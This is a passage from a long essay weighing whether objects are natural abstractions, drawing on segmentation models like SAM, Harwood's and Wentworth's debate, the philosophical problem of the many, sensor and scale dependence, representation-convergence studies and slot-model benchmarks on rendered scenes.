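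A few more clicks usually settle which object the user means. In photographs of people, the overlap with the correct outline rose from about 0.55 with one click to 0.90 with three. In a picture of a million pixels, a click's location gives at most about 20 bits, and marking it as inside or outside the object adds one. Three clicks therefore give at most 63 bits, whereas a freehand outline with 50 corners would take about 1,000. For three clicks to be enough, SAM must already treat only a small fraction of possible outlines as likely.

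This is good evidence that the menu is short, but the menu could be specific to humans. Mintun and colleagues began by encouraging professional annotators to outline things they could name or describe. SAM produced all 1.1 billion outlines in the released collection after learning from these annotators. The earlier comparison of segmentation systems suggests that different training can produce a different menu.

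Later versions still have to deal with ambiguity. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a click on a bicycle tyre in a video. If the rest of the bicycle only comes into view later, the click could have meant the tyre or the whole bicycle. In every frame, SAM 3 predicts three outlines for each object it tracks and uses the one with the highest confidence. Across 37 collections of images, its average overlap is 0.66 with one click, 0.81 with three and 0.85 with five. Its predecessor also had 0.66 with one click, so a better program doesn't seem to help much when the request is unclear.

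SAM 3 also accepts short phrases, which can be ambiguous too. A user who types "mirror" may or may not want the frame included. When Carion and colleagues trained the program without allowing for this, it tended to give several conflicting answers at once. So they trained two alternative output modules, correcting only the better one on each example, and added a component that predicts which module to use. This reduced overlapping outlines by 15 percent. Two modules worked best, and more than three were hard to train.

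Carion and colleagues also had three people independently outline the objects that the same phrases described. They scored agreement out of 100, combining whether people agreed that the phrase applied to the picture with how well their outlines matched. Random pairs of people scored 55.5, and the closest pair for each phrase scored 76.2. The researchers see this gap as a sign that the task is ambiguous. Some of the gap would appear even if people differed only through carelessness, because the best of three pairs scores higher on average than a random pair.

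Meta released the newest version, *SAM 3.1*, in March 2026. It takes the same kinds of prompt, and its main improvement is faster tracking of many objects at once.

Three outlines are sometimes too few. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) describes a user who wants only the skin of a face, when SAM's outline of the whole face includes the hair. The paper's solution is to adapt the prompts to each task. The skin has a clear edge at the hairline, so SAM's outlines missed an existing boundary rather than the user inventing one.

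*UnSAMv2* (2025) replaces the three outlines with a continuous control that ranges from small parts to whole objects, learned from 6,000 unlabelled images. *PinPoint3D* (2025) lists several methods with similar controls for three-dimensional scenes. Levels of detail could still be discrete, though an opponent could cite these controls as evidence of a continuum. *UnSAMv2* gives each training outline a setting based on its place in a hierarchy of parts and wholes, and such a hierarchy can have large gaps. A better test would be to change the setting slowly and measure the outline's size. Jumps from tyre to wheel to bicycle would indicate discrete levels, while smooth growth would indicate a continuum.

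### Two agents on a board of 36 pixels

A user's click shows the effect of purpose only indirectly, because the program has already learned what people tend to want. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood isolates purpose with a thought experiment about a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the board resets at random.

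Agent A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4 by 4 square. The agents are otherwise identical, and both have to use programs too short to include separate instructions for all 36 pixels. Harwood expects A's program to include "top half" and "bottom half", and B's to include "rim" and "middle", because neither agent has any use for the other's categories.

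This seems likely, and it is a clear case of purpose creating groupings. The pixels of a freshly reset board are independent, so no group of them shares any information, and the only natural latent is a constant. The two goals are also unrelated, since A's perfect board scores 18 of B's 36 points, the average for a random board. There are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways to choose a target colour for each square, and nothing about the board favours any of them.

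However, the board has almost none of the structure that might provide a menu in a kitchen. Both agents use the structure it has, namely separate squares, their colours and the cursor's position. Flipping one square leaves the others unchanged, so each square is an object by the rank test from the discussion of rendered images. The agents agree on what the 36 objects are but disagree about how to sort them. Similarly, a removal firm might choose six of twenty chairs for the first van. Only the firm's plan makes those six a group, but any such plan would still treat each chair as a unit.

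A commenter proposed letting both agents play on the same board. The agents' scoring rules favour the same colour on 18 squares and opposite colours on the rest, so the 18 would settle while the others kept flipping. To predict the flips, A would also need "rim" and "middle". Other agents' goals are part of an agent's environment, so they can make a grouping useful to an agent whose own goals are quite different.

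### Wentworth's reply and what would refute it

Wentworth replied that each environment offers a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. An agent with a narrow job may use only some of them, and agents with similar goals will tend to use similar subsets. But a fully general and capable agent has to be able to use nearly all of them, even if it learns some only when it needs them. On this view, a robot that only moves stacks might never represent single chairs, but a robot that has to do every job in the building would need to represent both chairs and stacks.

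The same reasoning applies to the pixel board. An agent that received a new goal every round couldn't have a grouping ready for each of the 69 billion goals, but it could describe any of them using rows, columns and colours. For example, the top half is rows 1 to 3, and the rim is every square whose row or column is 1 or 6. A general agent would probably keep those coordinates, because they don't depend on any one goal.

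Wentworth allows that an agent could reason without natural abstractions. It could work everything out at a lower level, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, but then it would predict badly. He expects reasoning that is correct and needs little computing power or data to go through natural abstractions. The pixel board is too small to show this difference in resources, since treating every square separately takes 36 rules instead of two, but on a board with a million squares it would take a million rules.

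An unusual goal doesn't always require an unusual summary. Suppose someone cares only about where one molecule in a sealed box of gas will be tomorrow. By then, collisions will have made its present position nearly useless for predicting where it is, so the best prediction depends on the size and shape of the box and the state of the gas as a whole, which is the same information anyone else would need.

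*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a further worry using the example of honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. People can learn what the dance means, but it took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees. Harwood doubts that this counts as converging naturally. The example supports Wentworth's claim that a general learner can acquire an abstraction it didn't start with, but it also shows that the learner may never do so without a reason. This is less of a problem for chairs, because almost any job in a furnished room gives a robot a reason to learn where the chairs are.

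It would count against Wentworth's reply if capable, general agents used different abstractions because their goals differed, which is the failure to converge that Wentworth himself named. It would also count against the reply if even narrow agents used a continuum of abstractions instead of a discrete set. Suppose we train many robots to do different jobs with the same chairs. One robot's basic unit is a chair without the last 10 mm of its legs, another's leaves out 20 mm, and so on, depending on the robot's training. If these robots also handled unfamiliar jobs as well as robots that represent whole chairs, with no more data or computing power, the reply would be wrong.

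We would have to measure how the robots do on unfamiliar jobs before looking at what they represent. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any exception as an agent that wasn't general enough. Harwood also reports a suggestion from Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, that would make the claim easier to test. Altair suggests that small changes in an agent's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in its abstractions should require exponentially different goals. Testing this would require a measure of how different two goals are, and Harwood knew of no work that provides one.

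### A million chairs in the place of one

Even the word "chair" may stand for more than one grouping. Philosophers call this the problem of the many, and an archived entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with a cloud. Thousands of droplets at a cloud's edge are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. The core of the cloud plus any selection of those droplets looks like a cloud and could rain like one. Just 50 doubtful droplets give 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about 10¹⁵. Loose fibres and flakes of varnish raise the same problem for a chair. According to *Too Many Cats* (Jones, 2010), Peter Unger concluded from this kind of argument that wherever there seems to be one cat or table, there are really many millions.

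This appears to conflict with the idea that there are only a few objects to choose from. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (López de Sa, 2014) describes two solutions from the philosopher David Lewis. Either only one of the candidates is a cat, though it is indeterminate which, or all of them are cats but overlap so much that they are almost one.

A defender of natural abstractions can make the idea of "almost one" precise by comparing the candidates' latents instead of their lists of atoms. A 6 kg wooden chair has about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms. Leaving out one atom half a metre from the centre moves the centre of mass by about 10⁻²⁷ m, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Leaving out a 0.1 g flake of varnish moves it by less than 0.01 mm. For any learner that tracks where the chair is, all these candidates count as a single abstraction. The set of natural abstractions can therefore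 be discrete even if no object has an exact boundary.

This answer still requires a decision about how similar two candidates must be, and philosophers face the same kind of problem. On one popular account, supervaluationism, "there is one chair here" is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making "chair" precise. *Many Many Problems* (Weatherson 2003) discusses Neil McKinnon's objection that nobody has a plausible theory of which ways are acceptable. A tolerance for errors in the latent would give one such theory, but we would still need a way to set the tolerance.

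Another response is to deny that there are any chairs or clouds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* considers this so counterintuitive that it should probably be rejected, unless the alternatives are just as bad. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by asking when several things make up a further thing. In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen answered that they do only when they form a living organism, so there are particles arranged like a chair but no chair. Lewis took the opposite view, that any things at all make up a further thing. On his view, if there are four chairs, there are 15 things made of whole chairs: the four chairs, six pairs, four sets of three and the stack. Daniel Filan's object made of bits of Jupiter, Mars and a hat also exists on this view.

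Neither view changes what a learner should expect. Particles arranged like a chair share a position and orientation whether or not they make up a further thing. But Lewis's view shows why the menu of candidate objects has to be short for it to be informative that purpose selects among them. If every collection of particles is already an object, it is trivially true that purpose always selects an object and never creates one. With 100 pieces there are about 10³⁰ collections, and picking one takes 100 bits, which is the same as deciding for each piece separately whether it belongs.

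### Selecting, combining and drawing new lines

By this measure, most of the cases support selection. The mover, the counter and the repairer use different groupings, but each follows a border that the others could find. The same is true of lines and sentences, and usually of shirts and the people in them. The removal firm and the pixel agents also combine units into new groups. Those groups depend on the goal, but the chairs and squares in them don't. An argument from the pixel board to the boundaries of ordinary objects therefore also has to show that purposes change the units themselves.

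Sometimes a purpose sets a border that nothing in the object marks. Suppose a decorator wants to paint the bottom 100 mm of every chair leg white. A learner could know everything about chairs and still be unable to guess that height. If a leg is 450 mm long, specifying the height to the nearest millimetre takes about 9 bits. Once the paint is on, anyone can see the line, including people with no interest in decorating. The two halves of A's finished pixel board are visible to everyone in the same way. People make many of the borders around them like this, so a later learner can find a grouping in the world that began as somebody's purpose.

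The case that we create boundaries is stronger where the world changes gradually and nobody has marked a boundary. A farmer may say a hill begins where the ground gets too steep to plough, and a cyclist may say it begins where she has to change gear. Both are responding to the same slope, and they would probably agree about where the top is. But the slope has no break at either boundary, and someone with a heavier bicycle would choose a third.

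## Two cameras and one gas: dependence on sensors and scale

The farmer and the cyclist see the same hill, but *Abstractions are not Natural* also considers two learners that see different things. One watches a scene through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. They have the same goals and the same freedom to explore, but the first will probably form an abstraction for "blue" and the second won't.

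Harwood expects defenders of natural abstractions to dismiss this difference because it obviously comes from the camera. But that reply limits the hypothesis to learners with similar sensors. If defenders also require similar environments, computing limits and goals, they approach what Harwood calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that learners identical in every respect form the same abstractions. Harwood would also offer, "in a combative mood", to describe, for any abstraction, a learner that lacks it.

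### Edges without colour

Arguments about objects are mainly about where things end, rather than surface properties such as blue. A common formula for converting a colour picture to grey adds 0.299 times the red value, 0.587 times the green and 0.114 times the blue, with each value on a scale from 0 to 255. A red cup with the values (200, 0, 0) and a green wall behind it with the values (0, 102, 0) both round to 60, so the cup's outline disappears.

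Such matches are rare and easily broken. If grey levels were spread evenly over the scale, two surfaces would come within one level of each other about 1 percent of the time. Under a lamp that gives 20 percent more red light and 20 percent less green, the cup's grey level becomes 72 and the wall's becomes 48. A real cup also has highlights and shading that change when it moves. So both learners should find the cup, though the one with the colour camera may find it sooner.

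The theorem about mediators and redundant latents makes this more precise. Wentworth and Lorell assume shared observations, which these two learners don't have, but one can calculate the grey picture from the colour picture. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the colour picture and let g turn colour into grey. If Λ′ is a redundant latent for the black-and-white learner, then

Λ′ = f₁(g(X₁)) = f₂(g(X₂)).

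One can therefore also calculate Λ′ from either part of the colour picture, so any mediator that the colour learner uses determines Λ′. If the black-and-white learner can read the cup's position off each part of its picture, then the colour learner's model also contains that position. But the black-and-white learner's model need not contain the cup's colour, even if the colour learner can read it off each part of the colour picture.

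Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not the colours. They also discuss William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They expect that the person couldn't do so immediately but would learn easily, and children born blind who later gained sight did learn quickly. Touch and sight therefore seem to convey the same shapes, although a learner needs experience to match them up.

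A depth camera measures how far away each point is. It easily detects a white cup in front of a white wall, but if it is accurate only to 2 mm, it misses a sheet of paper lying on a table. If a camera has 32 by 32 pixels for a scene 2 m wide, each pixel covers about 62 mm. A chair is about seven pixels wide and a cup is one or two, so two cups side by side appear as a single blob until somebody moves one of them. A camera with one pixel for the whole room can't detect any boundaries.

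These sensors mostly miss boundaries or merge neighbouring things. None of them groups half the cup with a corner of the table. A heat camera comes closer to producing a conflicting division, because it splits a half-full cup of hot coffee at the coffee's surface, which is a real boundary of the coffee but not of the cup.

### Is pressure natural for every observer?

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a published conversation, Soto (2024) asked Wentworth whether pressure is a useful summary of a gas only because people are large and care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle might have no use for it. Wentworth answered that this person would still need the usual summary, but he allowed an exception for someone who wants the tenth binary digit of the particle's position tomorrow. In a box a metre wide, that digit roughly corresponds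 to whether the particle will be in an odd or an even millimetre. No measurement today can predict it better than a guess, so this person needs no summary at all.

Soto objected that pressure is only one way to group the possible states of the gas. One could also group them by where the chosen particle is, and knowing the pressure doesn't help with that. Wentworth replied that observers can't freely choose which grouping to track. Their measurements determine which states they can tell apart, and they can choose only which of those distinctions to ignore. No measurement is infinitely precise, and because the gas is chaotic, small errors soon grow large.

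In room air, a molecule collides about seven billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its position by roughly 200. Someone who knew every position to within a trillionth of a molecule's width would lose track of the molecules after six collisions, in less than a nanosecond. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only one or two collisions. Predicting the motion one second ahead would require knowing the positions to about 16 billion decimal places.

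Soto concluded that an observer's sensors determine the limited set of distinctions it can make, and that a natural abstraction is a good summary of that set. An observer with different sensors has a different set and may have different summaries. Wentworth agreed.

This seems to conflict with Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), which says that for the gas it makes no difference whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the gas sets an upper limit on what observers can use. After a short time, no observer can use more than the few quantities that chaos leaves intact, but an observer with poor sensors may use fewer, as when someone with only a pressure gauge knows only the pressure.

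The same defence is weaker for a cup, because observers with different senses can disagree about a cup much more than about a gas. A cup isn't chaotic, so its painted pattern, chips and stains can last for decades. A learner may notice some of these and miss others, depending on whether it can see colour, feel texture or smell coffee.

A commenter on the conversation argued that the world still rules out most summaries. Anyone can define the point that has half of America's population on either side of it, but knowing that point doesn't help to predict much. Soto replied that a summary is only useful for predicting particular things, and that one can construct just as many things for one summary to help predict as for any other. This is true if every definable quantity counts equally. But eyes, hands and collisions respond to only a tiny share of those quantities, and any learner with a body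 has to deal with things that push on it.

### Coloured glass and thermometers

Wentworth replied to Harwood that learners with different sensors can still converge, but that the more their sensors differ, the more capable the learners have to be. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all three became useful to them. William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800, when a thermometer he had placed just beyond the red end of a spectrum warmed up.

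The black-and-white learner could do something similar with a sheet of red glass. Seen through the glass, the red cup stays fairly bright and the green wall turns nearly black. Three pictures, taken through red, green and blue glass, give the learner essentially everything the colour camera records.

A learner with the right filters might still not arrive at "blue". Another commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* suggested that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't, since a rerun of history would probably produce other units. Colour may be similar. Any learner with those filters can discover that surfaces reflect some wavelengths more than others, but people divide the spectrum as they do partly because their eyes have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell.

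Soto restated the reply from instruments in terms of sets of distinctions. A learner starts with the distinctions its sensors let it make and uses them to build something like a thermal camera, which lets it make new ones. Two learners that have reached this stage will keep adding distinctions, because more are sometimes useful, and their sets should become more similar. Wentworth's example of a goal that rewards adding distinctions is a game whose players don't find out how to win until late. Until then, their best strategy is to gather information and build general-purpose tools.

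The process can be slow, however. Infrared had always warmed people's skin, but for most of human history nobody identified it. Argon makes up nearly 1 percent of the air, but nobody isolated it until the 1890s, after Lord Rayleigh noticed that nitrogen taken from air was half a percent denser than nitrogen made chemically. A learner also needs a sense to read the instrument with, though another commenter on Harwood's post pointed out that one sense is often enough. Some deaf-blind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma.

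Soto accepted much of this but was left with the question of how much observers actually converge. One could define a natural abstraction as a good summary for most observers on average, but someone would have to decide which observers to count and how much weight to give each. If observers differ a lot, the average might suit none of them.

### Choices in the physics

Better instruments may not remove the dependence on the observer. In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg argues that people build instruments to suit their own senses and theories. A camera records the narrow band of light that people can see, at a speed that suits human vision, and people then choose which pictures to keep.

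Stakenborg also argues that even the standard summary of a gas involves choices. To define a gas's entropy, physicists divide the possible positions and velocities of its molecules into small cells and count the cells. Classical physics doesn't say how large the cells should be, so the entropy isn't uniquely defined. This seems a minor problem, because halving the cells in all six dimensions (three for position, three for velocity) adds 6 bits per molecule to the entropy of every state. The differences between states, which matter for an engine, stay the same.

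What the cells distinguish matters more than their size. Suppose a wall divides a box into equal halves, with neon-20 on the left and the same amount of the slightly heavier neon-22 on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the wall, an observer who can't tell the two kinds of neon apart sees nothing happen. An observer who can tell them apart calculates that the entropy rises by one bit per atom, and for a while sees two bodies of gas with a blurring boundary where the first observer sees a single body. Neither is wrong, and the second can recover the first's description by ignoring the difference between the two kinds.

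The larger argument in Stakenborg's essay is about scale. Physical theories for different scales don't always fit together neatly. An example is the bright curve that a lamp makes on the surface of a cup of coffee. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness along the curve, while wave theory predicts fine fringes. But the fringes follow a curve that comes from ray theory, so physicists use both theories to explain the pattern. Stakenborg concludes that each scale may have its own things and laws, and that pooling data from every scale wouldn't necessarily produce one consistent picture.

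This is a good argument against a single best description of everything. It is weaker against the claim that cups and chairs are natural abstractions, because the problem arises only in particular places and for particular quantities, and rays predict the light quite well away from the curve. A defender who expects different natural abstractions at different scales could accept most of the argument.

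Stakenborg has a rival explanation for the similarity between neural networks. People photograph and write about things roughly their own size, so networks trained on photographs and text learn about dogs and chairs rather than quarks and galaxies. The networks also have similar designs, which favour similar solutions. A network trained only on simulations of quantum physics or of the early universe might learn quite different concepts.

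### How alike separately trained networks are

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and training tasks. The networks that did better on a range of new visual tasks also resembled one another more. To compare vision networks with language models, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network treated as most similar and the ten other captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption, then counted the matches. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the scores reached only about 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

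They also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, such a network ends up treating observations a and b as similar to the degree

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If two sensors each give a different reading for every state of the world, these probabilities are the same for both, and the two networks arrive at the same similarities. The black-and-white camera breaks this condition, because it gives the same reading for the red cup and the green wall. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases agreement has a cap, set by how much information the two inputs share.

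*Reality and Practice* accepts both the measurements and the formula, but points out that the formula describes only what occurs together in the data. For example, Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colours much as people do, and that counting which colours appear together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement. A learner with no camera can therefore recover how colours relate to one another, but it learns this from people who have seen the colours, so it doesn't provide independent evidence.

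The low scores between vision and language may also overstate the agreement. If a small collection contains only one other picture of a car, it will be the nearest match for a car in both networks. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and agreement about the ten nearest items fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the collection, the nearest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision network and a car of the same make for a language model. Two vision networks or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more items.

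When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language stayed steady. So the networks share broad categories but arrange the members differently. This also affects how to interpret the neighbourhood agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, since ten items out of 1,024 is about 1 percent. Longer captions raised the agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

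In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that caption quality affects whether better language models agree more with vision networks. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision network was 0.26 on one set of short captions and 0.46 on another. It was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 after the researchers shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. With good captions, agreement between vision and language rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. These collections also had 1,024 items, so the trend concerns broad categories.

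Most of this is about whole pictures, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gets closer to objects. For each word, it finds the direction inside a network that most increases the network's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly matches these directions between vision and language models. The researchers took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to one region of a picture inside a model that handles both text and images. The second model then changed its answer about which object was in that region, but not its answers about other regions. The text model's concept therefore works as a label for something in a particular place, but it doesn't determine the thing's outline, since the researchers chose the region.

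Shared design explains some of the similarity too. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that chance inflates this measure, among others, but the comparison still shows that models can score high without learning anything about the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses a more practical test, connecting part of one network to part of another after both have learned to predict the same environment. For several pairs of good networks, a simple conversion between them preserved their ability to plan, though the networks' designs limited how far this held.

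Networks trained on something other than human-scale photographs and text would help separate the two explanations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some were given a molecule as a string of letters and others were given the positions of its atoms, yet the representations of these two kinds of model agreed more than those of vision and language models had in the work of Huh and colleagues. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

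So convergence isn't limited to things the size of dogs and chairs. But for familiar materials, Edamadaka and colleagues found that two models with different designs and the same training data were more alike than two with the same design and different data. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar descriptions that left out important information, and the models grouped by design rather than training data. Stakenborg's account predicts much of this, since it allows networks to converge separately at each scale. Edamadaka and colleagues didn't test whether a model of atoms and a model of photographs would represent a chair similarly, as they would have to if there were one universal set of abstractions.

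### A table at three scales

A wooden table shows how a change of scale affects boundaries. Suppose a cup stands on a 25 kg table, which contains about 2 × 10²⁷ atoms.

A molecule-sized observer who sees a region 10 nanometres across for a nanosecond finds a sharp boundary between wood and air, because the density of atoms drops more than a thousandfold within about a nanometre. But pores make up around 60 percent of the table's volume, and each has the same kind of boundary, so following the boundary wouldn't lead the observer around the table. The cup and the table touch only at the highest points of their surfaces, perhaps a tenth of a square millimetre in all, and the bonds inside each are dozens of times stronger than the attraction between the two.

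For someone who watches the room for a few minutes, the table is one rigid body and the cup is another. Suppose another observer sees one picture of the room a year for several centuries. The table keeps its shape from one picture to the next, even if people have moved it, but a given cup appears in only a few pictures. After 60 years somebody replaces one of the table's legs, and after 150 years somebody burns the table and its atoms scatter. If each picture were a year-long exposure, a table that people often moved would appear as a blur between sharp walls.

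| Boundary | Nanometres and nanoseconds | Metres and minutes | One picture a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and air | Sharp, but also around every pore | Sharp | Sharp until the fire |
| Cup and tabletop | A gap almost everywhere | Clear once somebody moves the cup | Clear, but only in a few pictures |
| Tabletop and glued leg | A layer of different molecules | Hidden while the joint holds | Clear when somebody replaces the leg |
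| Neighbouring wood molecules | Clear | Invisible | Invisible |

Boundaries appear and disappear as the scale changes, but they hardly move. The edge of the tabletop is not 10 cm further in at any scale, and half the cup and a corner of the table never form a unit. This fits the view that the world contains many boundaries and that an observer's scale determines which of them the observer picks out. But scale also changes which matter is worth treating as one thing. The molecule-sized observer has no use for the table, and someone watching a film that spans several thousand years might regard it as a brief stage in the movement of carbon from trees to air.

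### Which observers should agree

An observer with poor sensors may not converge on the same objects as others. A learner with a one-pixel camera or only a sense of smell can't find a cup unless it can build better sensors. Wentworth's version of the convergence claim covers only learners that can build such sensors and have a reason to. This is more plausible than claiming that all observers converge, but it is hard to test because every capable learner so far has had either human senses or data that humans collected.

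The claim that observers at the same scale converge has more experimental support, from vision networks and models of atoms. But sharing a scale isn't quite the right condition. A colour camera and a depth camera work at the same scale but miss different boundaries, and people learned about atoms despite being far larger than them.

Convergence holds up best for observers with overlapping information, and the argument about the two cameras extends to this case. Suppose Alice can work out some quantity from any large part of what she senses, and Bob can work out the same quantity from any large part of what he senses. That quantity is then a redundant latent for each of them, so any mediator that either of them uses determines it. If Alice sees the cup and Bob feels it, the cup's position and rough shape meet this condition, but its painted pattern doesn't. With real, noisy sensors, the agreement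 is approximate, and neither Alice's model nor Bob's has to treat the cup as a unit.

On this version, how much two learners agree depends on the world and on both sets of sensors, and it can change over time. At nine o'clock, a heat camera and a colour camera both show the outline of a cup of hot coffee. By noon the coffee has cooled to room temperature, and the outline barely appears on the heat camera.

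## Rendered scenes: experiments that could decide between the views

In a real kitchen, the coffee cools while the light changes and people move the cups, so it is hard to tell which change affected how a learner divides the scene. In a rendered scene, an experimenter can cool one cup and leave everything else unchanged. The rendering program also has a complete record of what is in the scene, so nobody has to judge from a photograph what would move if pushed.

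*ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) contains 50,000 pictures made with the 3D program Blender, each showing 3 to 10 shapes covered in materials such as brick, fabric and forest floor. Each picture comes with every object's outline, position, rotation and material, the distance to each visible point, the direction each surface faces, and the shadows. Other versions change one aspect of appearance at a time. In Camo, for example, a single material covers all the shapes and the background.

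These are static images, but a physics simulator can add motion. The experimenter then decides which pieces are joined, and how often and how hard something pushes them. The experimenter can also render the same run for a colour camera, a depth camera or a very low-resolution one, and learners with different tasks can train on it.

### From plain shapes to textured ones

Researchers have mostly used rendered scenes to test slot models. The usual score, the foreground adjusted Rand index, is based on pairs of pixels that lie on objects. It measures how consistently the model's grouping matches the programmer's on whether the two pixels in a pair belong together. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is the score expected by chance. A second score, mean overlap, matches each true outline with one of the model's outlines and includes the background.

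Karazija and colleagues trained many models on ClevrTex and on CLEVR, a collection of images of plain-coloured cubes, balls and cylinders. Slot Attention and IODINE are slot models. DTI assembles a picture from a learned set of cut-outs, and GNM from small crops. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | CLEVR: pixel pairs | ClevrTex: pixel pairs | CLEVR: overlap | ClevrTex: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
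| Slot Attention | 95.9 | 62.4 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| IODINE | 93.8 | 59.5 | 45.1 | 29.2 |
| DTI | 89.5 | 79.9 | 48.7 | 33.8 |
| GNM | 65.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 42.3 |

All four models did worse on textured scenes. The slot models seem to have relied on uniform colour. When Karazija and colleagues put plain-coloured shapes on textured backgrounds, Slot Attention scored 89.8 on pixel pairs. IODINE scored 75.3 on those scenes, but only 54.3 on textured shapes against a plain background. On Camo, the models that had partly worked on ClevrTex tended to separate light areas from dark ones. The ranking also depends on the score used, since GNM is the worst of the four by pixel pairs and the best by overlap.

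Later slot models recovered most of the loss. In a comparison in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024), the best slot model scored 92.9 on ClevrTex by pixel pairs, and the paper's own network, which has no slots, scored 88.5. But slot models had trouble with harder collections such as MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 scanned everyday objects in each scene. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports that the best of three slot models reached an overlap of 29.9 on MOVi-E, while two general outlining programs that had never trained on such scenes reached 63.8 and 69.7. The paper concludes that these programs have largely solved the problem of separating objects. But the first had learned from outlines that people drew, and the second, SAM, had learned mostly from outlines that an earlier version of SAM produced after training on human ones. Their success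 therefore mostly shows that human ways of outlining things carry over to new pictures.

Photographs remain difficult for models trained from scratch. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports that no model has learned from natural images both to divide a scene and to describe each piece. Models that divide photographs well rely on a fixed network pretrained on millions of images.

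### Why a good score doesn't settle the question

In ClevrTex, the programmer decided what counts as an object. Each object is a shape that the program placed in one step, at a random position and angle. If the shape collided with one already there, the program tried another position. The objects therefore never intersect, and their positions are almost independent. If a model recovers them, we learn that objects can be found in a world of separate, independently placed solids, but part of the dispute is whether real scenes, such as kitchens, are like that.

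The models are also designed to find separate things, and the programmer usually sets how many by choosing the number of slots. In *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested Slot Attention on CLEVR with 225 combinations of slot numbers during and after training. About 11 slots are enough for ten objects and a background. Models trained with far more slots cut objects into pieces, and models trained with far fewer merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training didn't fix this. The results were similar for two other slot models and four other datasets.

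The pieces can still be sensible. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) describes a slot model built on a pretrained network. The model grouped related objects together when it had too few slots and split objects into their parts when it had too many. This fits the idea that there is a short list of groupings in the world and something else determines the level of detail, in this case the number of slots the programmer chose.

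Scores then penalise every level of detail except the programmer's. Suppose the programmer outlines each chair in the stack of four, and each chair covers 100 pixels. Scored by pixel pairs, a model that treats the whole stack as one object gets 0, one that groups the chairs in two pairs gets 50, and one that cuts every chair in half gets 60. Yet by the earlier measure of shared information, the whole stack was a good division and the half-chairs weren't. Zimmermann and colleagues propose reporting precision and recall separately. Adjusted for chance, precision is 33 and recall 100 for the pairs of chairs, while precision is 100 and recall 42 for the half-chairs. These figures show whether a model divides the scene too coarsely or too finely, but only relative to the programmer's outlines.

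*When Slots Compete* (2026) still describes scoring models by overlap with the true outlines as standard practice. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) proposes testing instead how well a model's descriptions help a language model answer questions about a picture. This is a better measure of usefulness, but it is still circular, because people wrote the questions and asked about things people notice.

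### Calculating the errors before training anything

A better test would start with the physics, without using the outlines. The simulator records the position of every small piece of matter at every moment. Before any network is given a picture, one can use this record to calculate the mediation and redundancy errors of any candidate grouping, which measure how far it is from having a natural latent.

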